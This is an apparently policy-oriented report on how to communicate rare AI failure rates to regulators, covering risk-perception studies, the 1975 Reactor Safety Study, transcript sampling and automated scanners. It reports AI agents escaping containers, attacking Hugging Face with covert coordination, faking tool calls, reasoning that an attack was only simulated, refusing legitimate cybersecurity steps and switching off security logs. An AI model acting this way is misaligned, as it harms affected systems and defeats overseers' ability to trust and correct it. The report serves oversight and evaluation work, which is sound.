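Strong emotion can also make people less sensitive to probability. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. People typically offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful but harmless electric shock, they offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If a transcript of an AI failure provokes similarly strong emotion, officials might respond almost as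 strongly to a rare failure as to a common one.

Reassuring text may not undo this. Sunstein cites studies in which people became more concerned as they discussed an unlikely risk, even though most of what they heard was apparently trustworthy assurances that harm was very unlikely. A long explanation of why a failure is unlikely to recur could therefore keep readers' attention on the failure.

Stories influence people even when they state only that the event happened, so emotion is not the whole explanation. In a second experiment, Betsch and colleagues changed the number of bad stories but kept their share of all stories the same, and this made no difference. Readers seem to judge how common an event is from the share of stories in which it occurs.

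This could be a serious problem for a developer that publishes one failure transcript and no clean ones, because the failure is then the whole sample. Adding clean transcripts should help, but the developer would have to publish 9,999 of them to show a 1-in-10,000 failure in its true proportion.

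## Evidence from officials, experts and readers of AI risk information

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, patients or online volunteers, and they usually decided only for themselves. Regulators decide for other people, and many have years of relevant training. Studies of clinicians and security officials suggest that experts also respond to how a risk is presented, although those studies involved far higher probabilities than those of rare AI failures.

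Nobody appears to have run a description–experience experiment with policymakers, or compared their responses to a live demonstration of an AI failure with their responses to a stated failure rate. The closest studies are Wegwarth's opioid trials with doctors and pharmacists, but these did not use random draws.

### Security officials

Political scientists disagree about whether officials share the public's biases. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested this with 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that statements about international affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90%, the statement was true only 58% of the time. Online workers who answered the same surveys were similarly overconfident.

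Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. Their considered judgments may also be better than their quick survey answers. Friedman cites a study that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. An official's first impression of a set of transcripts may therefore be much less reliable than her agency's final assessment.

The officials in that study produced probabilities, whereas readers of a risk report receive them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied both tasks in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* to test a common objection that numbers make weak evidence look strong. For example, a 2007 US intelligence report on Iraq omitted numerical probabilities because they "would imply more rigor than we intend." If this objection is right, a developer has a good reason to write "very low" instead of a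 number.

Participants read invented scenarios about rescuing hostages, launching a drone strike and helping local forces fight insurgents. Some read probabilities in words, such as "likely," and others read numbers, such as 65%. They then rated their support for the action on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much lower support was among people who read numbers:

| Participants | Hostage rescue with middling odds | All scenarios |
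|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | 0.92 points | 0.10 points |
| 199 officials at Air University | 0.81 points | Not tested |
| 1,458 online volunteers | 0.98 points | 0.45 points |

In the hostage scenario, all three groups became more cautious by about the same amount. The Air University officials' average support for waiting for further information also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11. Across all the scenarios, however, the effect on the War College officials was too small to distinguish from zero. Numbers may make officials more cautious about only some decisions.

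The numbers may also have been lower than the probabilities people inferred from the words. Friedman and colleagues replaced each phrase with a number near the middle of its official range. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 80% has good reason to support a rescue less when the report gives the chance as 65%. The experiment therefore can't show whether precision itself made people cautious.

The results weaken the case for avoiding numbers, but they don't show how officials would react to a very small probability. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected location ranged from 50% to 80%, so a reader could easily imagine the mission failing. A stated failure rate of 0.01% might reassure an official more than the word "rare" would.

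When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. An agency might therefore benefit from asking developers for numerical probabilities, but it might need to train its own staff before asking them to estimate any.

### Clinicians who decide whether to release a patient

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists make decisions like a regulator's, because someone else suffers if they release a patient who turns out to be violent. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked such clinicians to judge the risk that hospital patients would harm someone within six months of discharge. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of a professional academy, and 409 replied.

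In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe a study in which two groups of clinicians read another expert's estimate of a patient's risk of violence. When the estimate said that 20 out of every 100 patients like "Mr. Jones" would commit an act of violence, 41% of the clinicians would have refused to discharge him. In the group that read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% would have refused.

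Follow-up studies suggested that the percentage made people think of one person who would probably harm nobody, while the frequency made them imagine the violent patients. One participant pictured "some guy going crazy and killing someone." The difference between percentages and frequencies was much larger than health research usually finds, perhaps because clinicians who deal with violent patients form such pictures unusually easily.

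We can't tell which group made better decisions. If a hospital kept 100 such patients, it would prevent violence by 20 of them and detain 80 who would have harmed nobody. Weighing that violence against those detentions is a moral and legal question. But the risk was the same in both formats, so clinicians' willingness to accept it should not have depended on the wording.

The format also affected clinicians' own probability estimates. They gave lower estimates when the answer scale had more options for small probabilities, and training in making such judgments did not remove the effect. Clinicians who answered in frequencies gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in probabilities, but they considered a patient more dangerous at any given estimate. An agency that asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe could therefore get a lower answer by adding "1 in 10,000"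 and "1 in a million" to the options on its form.

*Communicating Violence Risk*, a later survey of 226 clinical psychologists, tested whether a vivid description of the possible violence would have a similar effect. Both vivid descriptions and frequencies led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities, whose jobs most resembled the decision in the survey. Similarly, AI regulators might react more strongly to a vivid failure transcript than students did to stories about vaccine side effects.

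The 2019 Palo Alto University study *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* found that jurors who received only a category label for a defendant's risk of violence greatly overestimated that risk, but the format did not affect their decisions about sentencing and release. Officials might likewise misread the label "very low" without making a different decision.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s, US nuclear regulators, much like AI developers now, had to describe the risk of a disaster that had never happened. In March 1972, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to discuss a study of major reactor accidents. The adviser was persuaded but troubled by the idea, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some AEC officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe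 by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history page *Reactor Safety Study*.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to calculate probabilities. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works back to possible causes, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails once in 50 attempts. The reactor core would melt by this route once in 50,000 years. The team added up the probabilities of many such routes, using failure data for individual parts, to estimate the probability of an accident nobody had seen.

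The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the results in October 1975. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion a year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It also compared the yearly chances of accidents and natural disasters that would kill at least 1,000 people:

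| Event | Chance per year of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 |
| Fire | 1 in 200 |
| Airplane crash | 1 in 2,000 |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 nuclear plants | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These comparisons gave readers the kind of context that Kunreuther and colleagues later found people need to judge small probabilities. But they also made the reactor figure, which came from a model, seem as well established as the other probabilities, many of which came from historical records.

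According to notes under the summary's graphs, the reactor probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the 1-in-a-million figure might be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 5 million. The main table of individual risks gave only the single figure "1 in 5,000,000,000."

The table of disasters counted only deaths soon after an accident. A separate table showed that an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year could cause 170 additional cancers a year, compared with 17,000 that would occur anyway in the exposed population. The summary described most of the additional cancers as spread over a few decades. Readers would have had to calculate the total themselves, which would be 3,400 even if the rate stayed at 170 a year for only 20 years.

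Operating experience was too limited to confirm the estimated core-melt rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, 300 times the estimate. Nearly all the evidence for such a low rate therefore had to come from the model.

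The NRC publicly endorsed the study and called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks." Members of Congress soon questioned this, and Representative Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, particularly about the executive summary. In July 1977 the commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

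Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the basic method of the Reactor Safety Study and recommended that the NRC use that method more widely. But they found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and they could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study lacked data on many failures, used some poor statistical methods and did not deal adequately with common causes that could disable several safety systems at once.

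Fault trees multiply probabilities, so shared causes of failure can make their estimates too low. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. If a fire or a maintenance error also disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about 11 times as often. Anthropic's argument from several separate checks has the same weakness, because one cause could make several checks fail.

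The review group was particularly critical of the executive summary, which was by far the part of the study most widely read by policymakers and the public. Lewis and colleagues called it "a poor description of the contents of the report" and thought it did not convey the full consequences of an accident or emphasize uncertainty enough. The main report was also difficult to check, because readers could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end.

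In January 1979 the commission accepted these findings. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent the new policy to three congressional committees. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and announced that it no longer considered the numerical estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It also gave its staff detailed instructions:

- They could distribute the study or its summary only with the Lewis report and the commission's new statement attached.
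- They could not compare the study's overall results with other risks without indicating how uncertain the results were.
- They could use its probabilities to compare reactor designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.
- They had to find out which earlier decisions had relied on the study.

The NRC still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, but it distinguished between uses that required an accurate absolute probability and those that only required a sensible ranking. An AI regulator could make a similar distinction. A developer's risk model might be good enough to show that one safeguard reduces risk more than another, even if nobody should rely on its estimate of the total risk.

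Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor core partially melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, the study's estimate would have implied about a 2% chance of at least one melt. The accident is some evidence that the true probability was higher, though one accident can't prove the estimate wrong.

This case shows that an official summary can leave readers more confident than the underlying analysis justifies, even when the notes state the uncertainty, and that a regulator may repeat the summary's message instead of correcting it. But it doesn't show whether officials gave the stated probabilities too much or too little weight. Nobody compared them with officials who had received the same evidence in another format, and the review group did not know the right probability either. The case is well known because the summary failed,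 so it also doesn't show how often such summaries mislead people.

### Readers of AI risk information

Researchers have begun to test how people use documents about AI risk, but have mostly measured ease of use. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short card designed to replace a long report on a proposed use of AI. The card lists the system's purpose, risk level under the EU AI Act, benefits, risks, and ways to reduce those risks. Twelve people helped design it in focus groups.

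The researchers then tested the card online with 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Each participant used either the card or a full report to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

This task is realistic because compliance staff do write such recommendations. But someone can write a clear, well-argued email while badly misjudging how likely the harm is. The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study was much easier to use than the main report, but the Lewis group objected that it misrepresented the risk. A test of ways to report rare AI failures would have to check whether readers understood the probability and its uncertainty, as well as how quickly they finished.

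Bogucka and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people without technical expertise found short AI model cards easier to understand than long ones, but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading the short version. Shortening a risk report may therefore affect how much readers trust the model, even if the stated risk stays the same.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built and studied something closer to experience, an AI system that helps a person write a story about how a distant risk could affect her own life. It asks about her circumstances, invents the start of a scenario and suggests phrases as she writes. The risks were not about AI. The first experiment had 1,007 US adults, and those who used the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. The second had 894 participants, and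 those who used the system wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

Other participants read a story by an expert or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effect of the personalized stories in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread in people's answers:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
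|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but they affected policy support much more for satellites than for science funding. Chance could explain the 0.10. Making officials feel that an AI failure could affect them might therefore do little to change their decisions, at least on some subjects.

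In the science experiment, the personalized stories increased policy support among people who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect on those who knew more. If officials resemble the better-informed participants, stories may influence them less. The satellite experiment gives less reason to expect this, because its stories increased support among both more and less informed participants.

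Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure how likely participants thought the events were, so we can't tell whether people had previously given the risks too little weight or whether the stories made them give too much. A personalized story, like a selected failure transcript, could help an official understand what would happen to the people her agency protects, but she would still need a separate estimate of the probability.

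### What one lawmaker asked Anthropic to show

There is little direct evidence about which formats officials want, but Casar detailed what he found missing from Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity incidents. He first wrote to the company on August 10 and considered its reply two weeks later "insufficient." He complained that Anthropic had not released the logs, and he still wanted the task prompts it had given the models and an account of what their reasoning traces showed.

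He was also dissatisfied with the numbers. He asked what the 141,006 runs covered and wanted to know how many times in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorized container. He saw transcripts as a supplement to counts.

Casar wanted the logs mainly so that outsiders could check Anthropic's claims. The company had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. A lower or more precise failure rate would not have answered his objection, because he doubted the explanation behind the number.

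Casar was particularly troubled by one detail of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's reply, Mythos 5 first reasoned that uploading its malicious package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. Casar saw this as a model reasoning its way past its own correct conclusion, a concern that a count of three incidents could not have raised.

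However, a model's written reasoning can be misleading, and Anthropic changed its interpretation of these transcripts after further experiments. Casar had asked for the results of those experiments too, along with a complete timeline and the full findings of METR's independent review. His requests suggest that an official investigating a serious incident may need both the original record and evidence about how to interpret it.

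The letter is only one lawmaker's view, and Casar was already critical of Anthropic when he wrote it. An official deciding whether to approve a model before anything has gone wrong might ask for different information. The letter also can't show how reading the logs would have affected his judgment of the risk.

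## Formats for a model card and a regulator briefing compared

If a developer can describe a rare failure in only one way, the evidence favors reporting the number of failures with its margin of uncertainty, restated for a period of use that matters to the reader. Transcripts can then show what the failure looks like and whether the tests worked as intended. Nobody appears to have tried this combination on officials, so the advice below rests partly on experiments and partly on judgment.

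### One failure in six formats

Suppose an AI agent that maintains companies' servers switches off a security log without permission in 1 out of 50,000 runs. Its users start a million runs a month, so it causes about 20 failures a month. The developer doesn't know the true rate. It found four failures in 200,000 test runs, which is the expected number, but it could easily have found two or seven.

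| Format | What most readers would see | Likely error | Strength of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: "The risk of log tampering is very low" | Two words without a scale | Some readers imagine several percent of runs, others practically none | Strong that readers will disagree, weak on which error is more common |
| Rate: "0.002% of runs" | A number too small to compare with anything familiar | Readers react much as they would to a rate ten times higher or lower | Moderate |
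| Count with interval: "4 failures in 200,000 runs (95% interval 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 20,000)" | A few failures in a great many runs | Probably the smallest of the six, in either direction | Weak |
| 100 random transcripts | No failure, for 99.8% of readers | Too little weight | Strong, if readers know nothing else about the failure |
| Selected failures: the four failed runs | A failure every time | Too much weight | Moderate |
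| Simulator in which each draw is a month | 12 to 29 failures in about 95% of months | Readers grasp the monthly number, but may become more or less willing to accept it | Weak |

The prediction for random transcripts is the most certain because it is mostly arithmetic. A reader would need to see about 150,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

The prediction for selected failures is based on the vaccine experiments by Betsch and colleagues, in which readers responded to the share of stories that described bad outcomes. That share is 100% in a set of four failed runs, though a server log may move readers less than a personal account of illness.

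The theories conflict on how officials would respond to the rate. Prospect theory's formula for losses gives a 1-in-50,000 chance about 29 times its proper weight, yet people in the insurance studies offered to pay the same amount to avoid risks that differed a hundredfold. An official might overreact to log tampering or ignore it, and in either case might not notice if the next model's rate were ten times higher. Writing "1 in 50,000" instead of "0.002%" would probably increase concern without making it easier to compare the two models.

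In Klingebiel and Zhu's experiments, people who read counts came closest to giving rare outcomes their proper weight, though chance could explain that result. A count also shows how much testing lies behind the estimate. Here the interval corresponds to 5 to 51 failures a month, so an official who staffs an incident team for 20 should know that the tests are also compatible with 50. Evaluators often leave out such intervals. Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness tests of hiring software and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability.

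The simulator's effect is the hardest to predict of all the formats. Simulators led investors to take more risk in some trials but had almost no effect in the largest replication, and none of those trials involved events that happen 20 times a month.

### A run, a day or a month

The effect of a simulator depends heavily on what each draw represents. These figures all describe the same agent, assuming a 30-day month and independent failures:

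| Each draw is | Average failures per draw | Draws with at least one failure | Users who see a failure within 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run | 0.00002 | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| An hour of deployment | 0.03 | 2.7% | 43% |
| A day of deployment | 0.67 | 49% | Practically all |
| A month of deployment | 20 | Practically all | Practically all |

If each draw represents one run, only 1 user in 2,500 will see a failure within 20 draws, and the rest may conclude that failures never happen. Every user will see failures in every draw if each one represents a month instead. By choosing what a draw represents, a developer could make the agent look nearly flawless or constantly at fault without entering a false number.

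The unit should match the reader's exposure. A regulator is responsible for the whole deployment, so a month of all runs is sensible. A company that uses the agent for 1,000 runs a month has only a 2% chance of a failure in any month and a 21% chance over a year. Showing its managers a simulated month of the whole deployment would greatly exaggerate the company's risk. A model card has both kinds of reader, so it could give the rate per run, with worked figures for a small customer and for the whole deployment.

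Stating a risk over a longer period doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the flood experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, stating the risk over more years made people buy more insurance even when it was a bad bargain. An official who sees 20 failures every month might demand a safeguard that costs more than the failures do. She would need to know the typical harm from one failure to judge whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

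The simulator should also show how many failures each month contains. Suppose a competing agent fails a tenth as often, or twice a month on average. It would still have at least one failure in 86% of months, compared with nearly 100% for the first agent. Officials who saw only "failure" or "no failure" would think the two agents were similar.

The true failure rate is uncertain, so to simulate realistic months, the program should pick one rate that fits the test results and keep it for a whole simulated year. If it picked a new rate every month, high and low months would average out, and users would never see what a year at 50 failures a month looks like. The program also has to allow for failures that share a cause. If a faulty update caused all of a year's failures in one month, that month would have 240 and the other eleven none, instead of 12 to 29 in each.

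### A combined format

A document could put the formats together so that each supplies what the others lack. For log tampering it might contain:

| Part | Contents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count with interval | 4 failures in 200,000 test runs, or about 20 a month in deployment (5 to 51) | Experiments support giving a number, and show that the period affects decisions; support for counts over rates is tentative |
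| Random transcripts | 20 runs that the regulator drew from the 200,000 | Arithmetic and evaluators' experience |
| Selected transcripts | All four failures, under the heading "Selected because they are failures" | Experiments show that such cases are influential; the heading is a design judgment |
| Shares | Each random transcript stands for 10,000 runs, and each failure only for itself | Indirect experimental support |
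| What was never tested | For example, runs longer than a day, or several agents working together | Design judgment |

The 20 random transcripts will almost certainly contain no log tampering. They are included so that readers can check whether the 200,000 runs belong in the denominator. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that the institute reads transcripts because average pass rates "can flatten important nuances" when used alone.

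*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers tested AI agents on cybersecurity challenges and got unexpectedly low scores. The transcripts showed that some agents had called key steps "too dangerous" and refused them, or had stopped halfway. A reader with only the scores would have concluded that the agents lacked the skill.

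The same problem could make a failure rate look too low. If half of the 200,000 runs had ended early because a tool was missing, the agent would have had only about 100,000 real opportunities to tamper with a log, and the rate would be 1 in 25,000. Someone who read twenty random transcripts would almost certainly find a fault that affected half the runs, and would have an 88% chance of finding one that affected a tenth.

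Readers should not mix the two sets of transcripts, because someone who reads all 24 together sees failures in 17% of them, more than 8,000 times the true rate. Dubois and colleagues recommend using examples to communicate a finding and basing conclusions on statistics for all the runs. They also advise evaluators to oversample rare but important cases, which is another reason to state what share of runs each set represents.

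The evidence is mixed on whether readers will heed a heading that marks the failures as selected. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argue in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people are more likely to reason statistically when the sampling process and the role of chance are clear. That supports including a plain sentence on how each set was drawn.

But Changing Minds' *Biased sampling* describes a 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett in which people read a hardship story about a woman on welfare and generalized from it even when the researchers had told them she was atypical. A heading alone may therefore do little to stop readers from generalizing from failed transcripts. Repeating "4 of 200,000 runs" at the top of each one might work better, since readers in other studies ignored definitions that were not right beside the phrase they explained.

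Existing rules offer some support for the list of untested conditions. The European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for a model's safety. If one of those conditions occurs, that is a reason to update the report. A list of untested conditions could work the same way. Once customers start running the agent for several days at a time, the developer would have to test it on such runs or withdraw the estimate for them.

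The public model card and the confidential briefing could share this structure but differ in length. The card might give the count, the monthly figure, the untested conditions and one edited failure. The briefing would add the full transcripts and the right to draw more. People worked faster with the short card that Bogucka and colleagues tested, but designers have to watch even small details such as color, since red increased perceived risk in research the paper cites.

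After a serious incident, a briefing would need more than records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to have complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models themselves. An official could then ask whether a model that switched off a log would still have done so in a slightly different situation.

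### Who chooses the transcripts

A developer that draws its own "random" sample of transcripts can get a flattering one without lying outright, by trying different random seeds until it likes the result. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random draw, and the same seed and list always produce the same sample. If 10% of runs contain something embarrassing, a random set of 20 will include none of those runs 12% of the time, so the developer would need to try about eight seeds on average to get a clean set.

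The simplest safeguard is for the developer to give the regulator a numbered list of all runs before the regulator makes the draw. Alternatively, they could agree on the seed and the order of the list before testing begins. The developer must then have no way to reorder the list, because anyone who knows the seed knows which positions it will select.

These precautions guard against developers hiding common problems, but they make little difference to log tampering, because even an honest draw of 20 would miss it 99.96% of the time. A dishonest developer could hide a failure that rare more effectively by leaving runs off the list. Runs can also be omitted for innocent reasons. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs while preparing their data, which is a normal step in checking a test. But a run may be incomplete because the agent broke something, so the list should include excluded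 runs and the reason for each exclusion.

An investigation in August 2026 shows how an outsider can check a list for gaps. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These transcripts could show how the attack worked, but they were a poor guide to what the other agents on the board had done.

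After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If they had traced all 100 messages, the missing share would be below about 3% by the rule of three. A regulator could run the same check with any second record of what agents did, such as a customer's server logs.

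The models may also alter the record. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the transcript showed a different command from the one they ran. All the faked calls METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that an agent had successfully edited its logs. No method of sampling transcripts protects against this, which is another reason to compare them with a record that the agents could not change.

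### Dangerous and private content

The usual way to handle dangerous or private content is to give different readers different versions. Under the European Commission's Code, developers send the AI Office unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, it received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what information public readers would not see.

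If a developer redacts a random sample by replacing each transcript it can't release with another one, the published set will look more harmless than the original. It would be better to leave a labeled gap, such as "transcript 14 of 20: withheld because it contains working attack code." Readers would then know that 1 of the 20 runs involved such code. This recommendation is a design judgment based on the purpose of a random sample.

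An outside reviewer can also tell readers whether anything important was removed from a report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's investigation, and it limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased other excerpts, marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, and stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. The public still has to trust METR, which depends on developers for access. METR acknowledged that it had considered how its report might affect developers' willingness to invite investigators in future.

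### Long transcripts and AI summaries

Reading even 20 transcripts can take a long time. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that many of the 6,390 test transcripts in its case study were equivalent to dozens of pages. At two minutes a page, reading 20 transcripts of 40 pages each would take about 27 hours. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read.

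Officials can save time by reading selectively. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others, or about five turns on either side of an important moment. For the four failures, an official could read the steps just before and after the agent switched off the log. She should still read a few random transcripts in full, because whoever chooses the excerpts has to judge what is important.

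Evaluators increasingly use AI models to do most of the transcript reading. Dubois and colleagues' guide explains how to build a scanner, an automated tool that looks for one kind of behavior in every transcript. Staff of the UK and US government institutes and METR contributed to the guide. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is free software for building scanners. It can process thousands of transcripts and compare a scanner's results with human labels. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used similar tools to catch models cheating on its tests, and its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the guide as part of an effort to develop shared practices.

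Scanners can be very accurate on common behavior, such as refusals, where one agreed with human labels 99% of the time. That accuracy would not be enough for a failure as rare as log tampering. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean runs would produce about 2,000 false alarms alongside the four real failures. Checking the false alarms at ten minutes each would take a person 333 hours.

Missed failures are harder to discover. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to check a sample of the transcripts that a scanner did not flag. But if the scanner had missed four more failures among 198,000 unflagged runs, reading 1,000 of those runs would give only a 2% chance of finding one. They also suggest using artificial examples when real ones are scarce. A regulator could secretly add 50 transcripts with known log tampering and count how many the scanner flagged. The test would be informative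 only if the artificial failures resembled real ones.

Written summaries are riskier than flags because they also interpret what happened. METR used AI agents to analyze the Hugging Face transcripts, which cost about $400,000 in model use, or $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in one early draft, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

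The analyses also tended to take the viewpoint of the agents they described. One summary did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the analyses, had itself taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident it would have caught a lie.

A regulator can reduce these risks by using models from several developers, since models sometimes favor text by similar models, and by requiring each summary to cite the lines it relies on. Summaries should also copy the original numbers. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that the subject alone, such as floods or restaurant recommendations, could affect how well models matched words to probabilities. They also cite research in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario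 was more severe, when an official would most need an explanation.

### Simulating a catastrophe that nobody has seen

A catastrophe simulator has only somebody's judgment to draw on, and its smooth operation could make that judgment look like a measurement.

Sampled outcomes would also be a poor way to show how much expert opinions differ. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100,000. An official who watches 100 simulated years will see no catastrophe 90% of the time with the first estimate and 99.9% of the time with the second. She will usually be reassured in both cases, although the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

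Here too, the developer could use a larger unit and show the two estimates side by side as blocks of 100,000 simulated years, one with about 100 catastrophes and the other with about one, so that the official sees how much depends on whose estimate she accepts. When knowledge is limited, Wilson and colleagues recommend giving a range of probabilities and rating that knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. For an AI catastrophe, the rating would normally be "weak," and it should stay on the screen while the simulation runs.

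Such a display is safer to use for comparing safeguards than for deciding whether a model is safe enough. US nuclear regulators made the same distinction after the Reactor Safety Study. If a safeguard halves the number of simulated catastrophes under both analysts' estimates, the official has some reason to require it even though she can't tell which estimate is more accurate. That conclusion assumes the safeguard works half the time, which the developer would have to support with tests.
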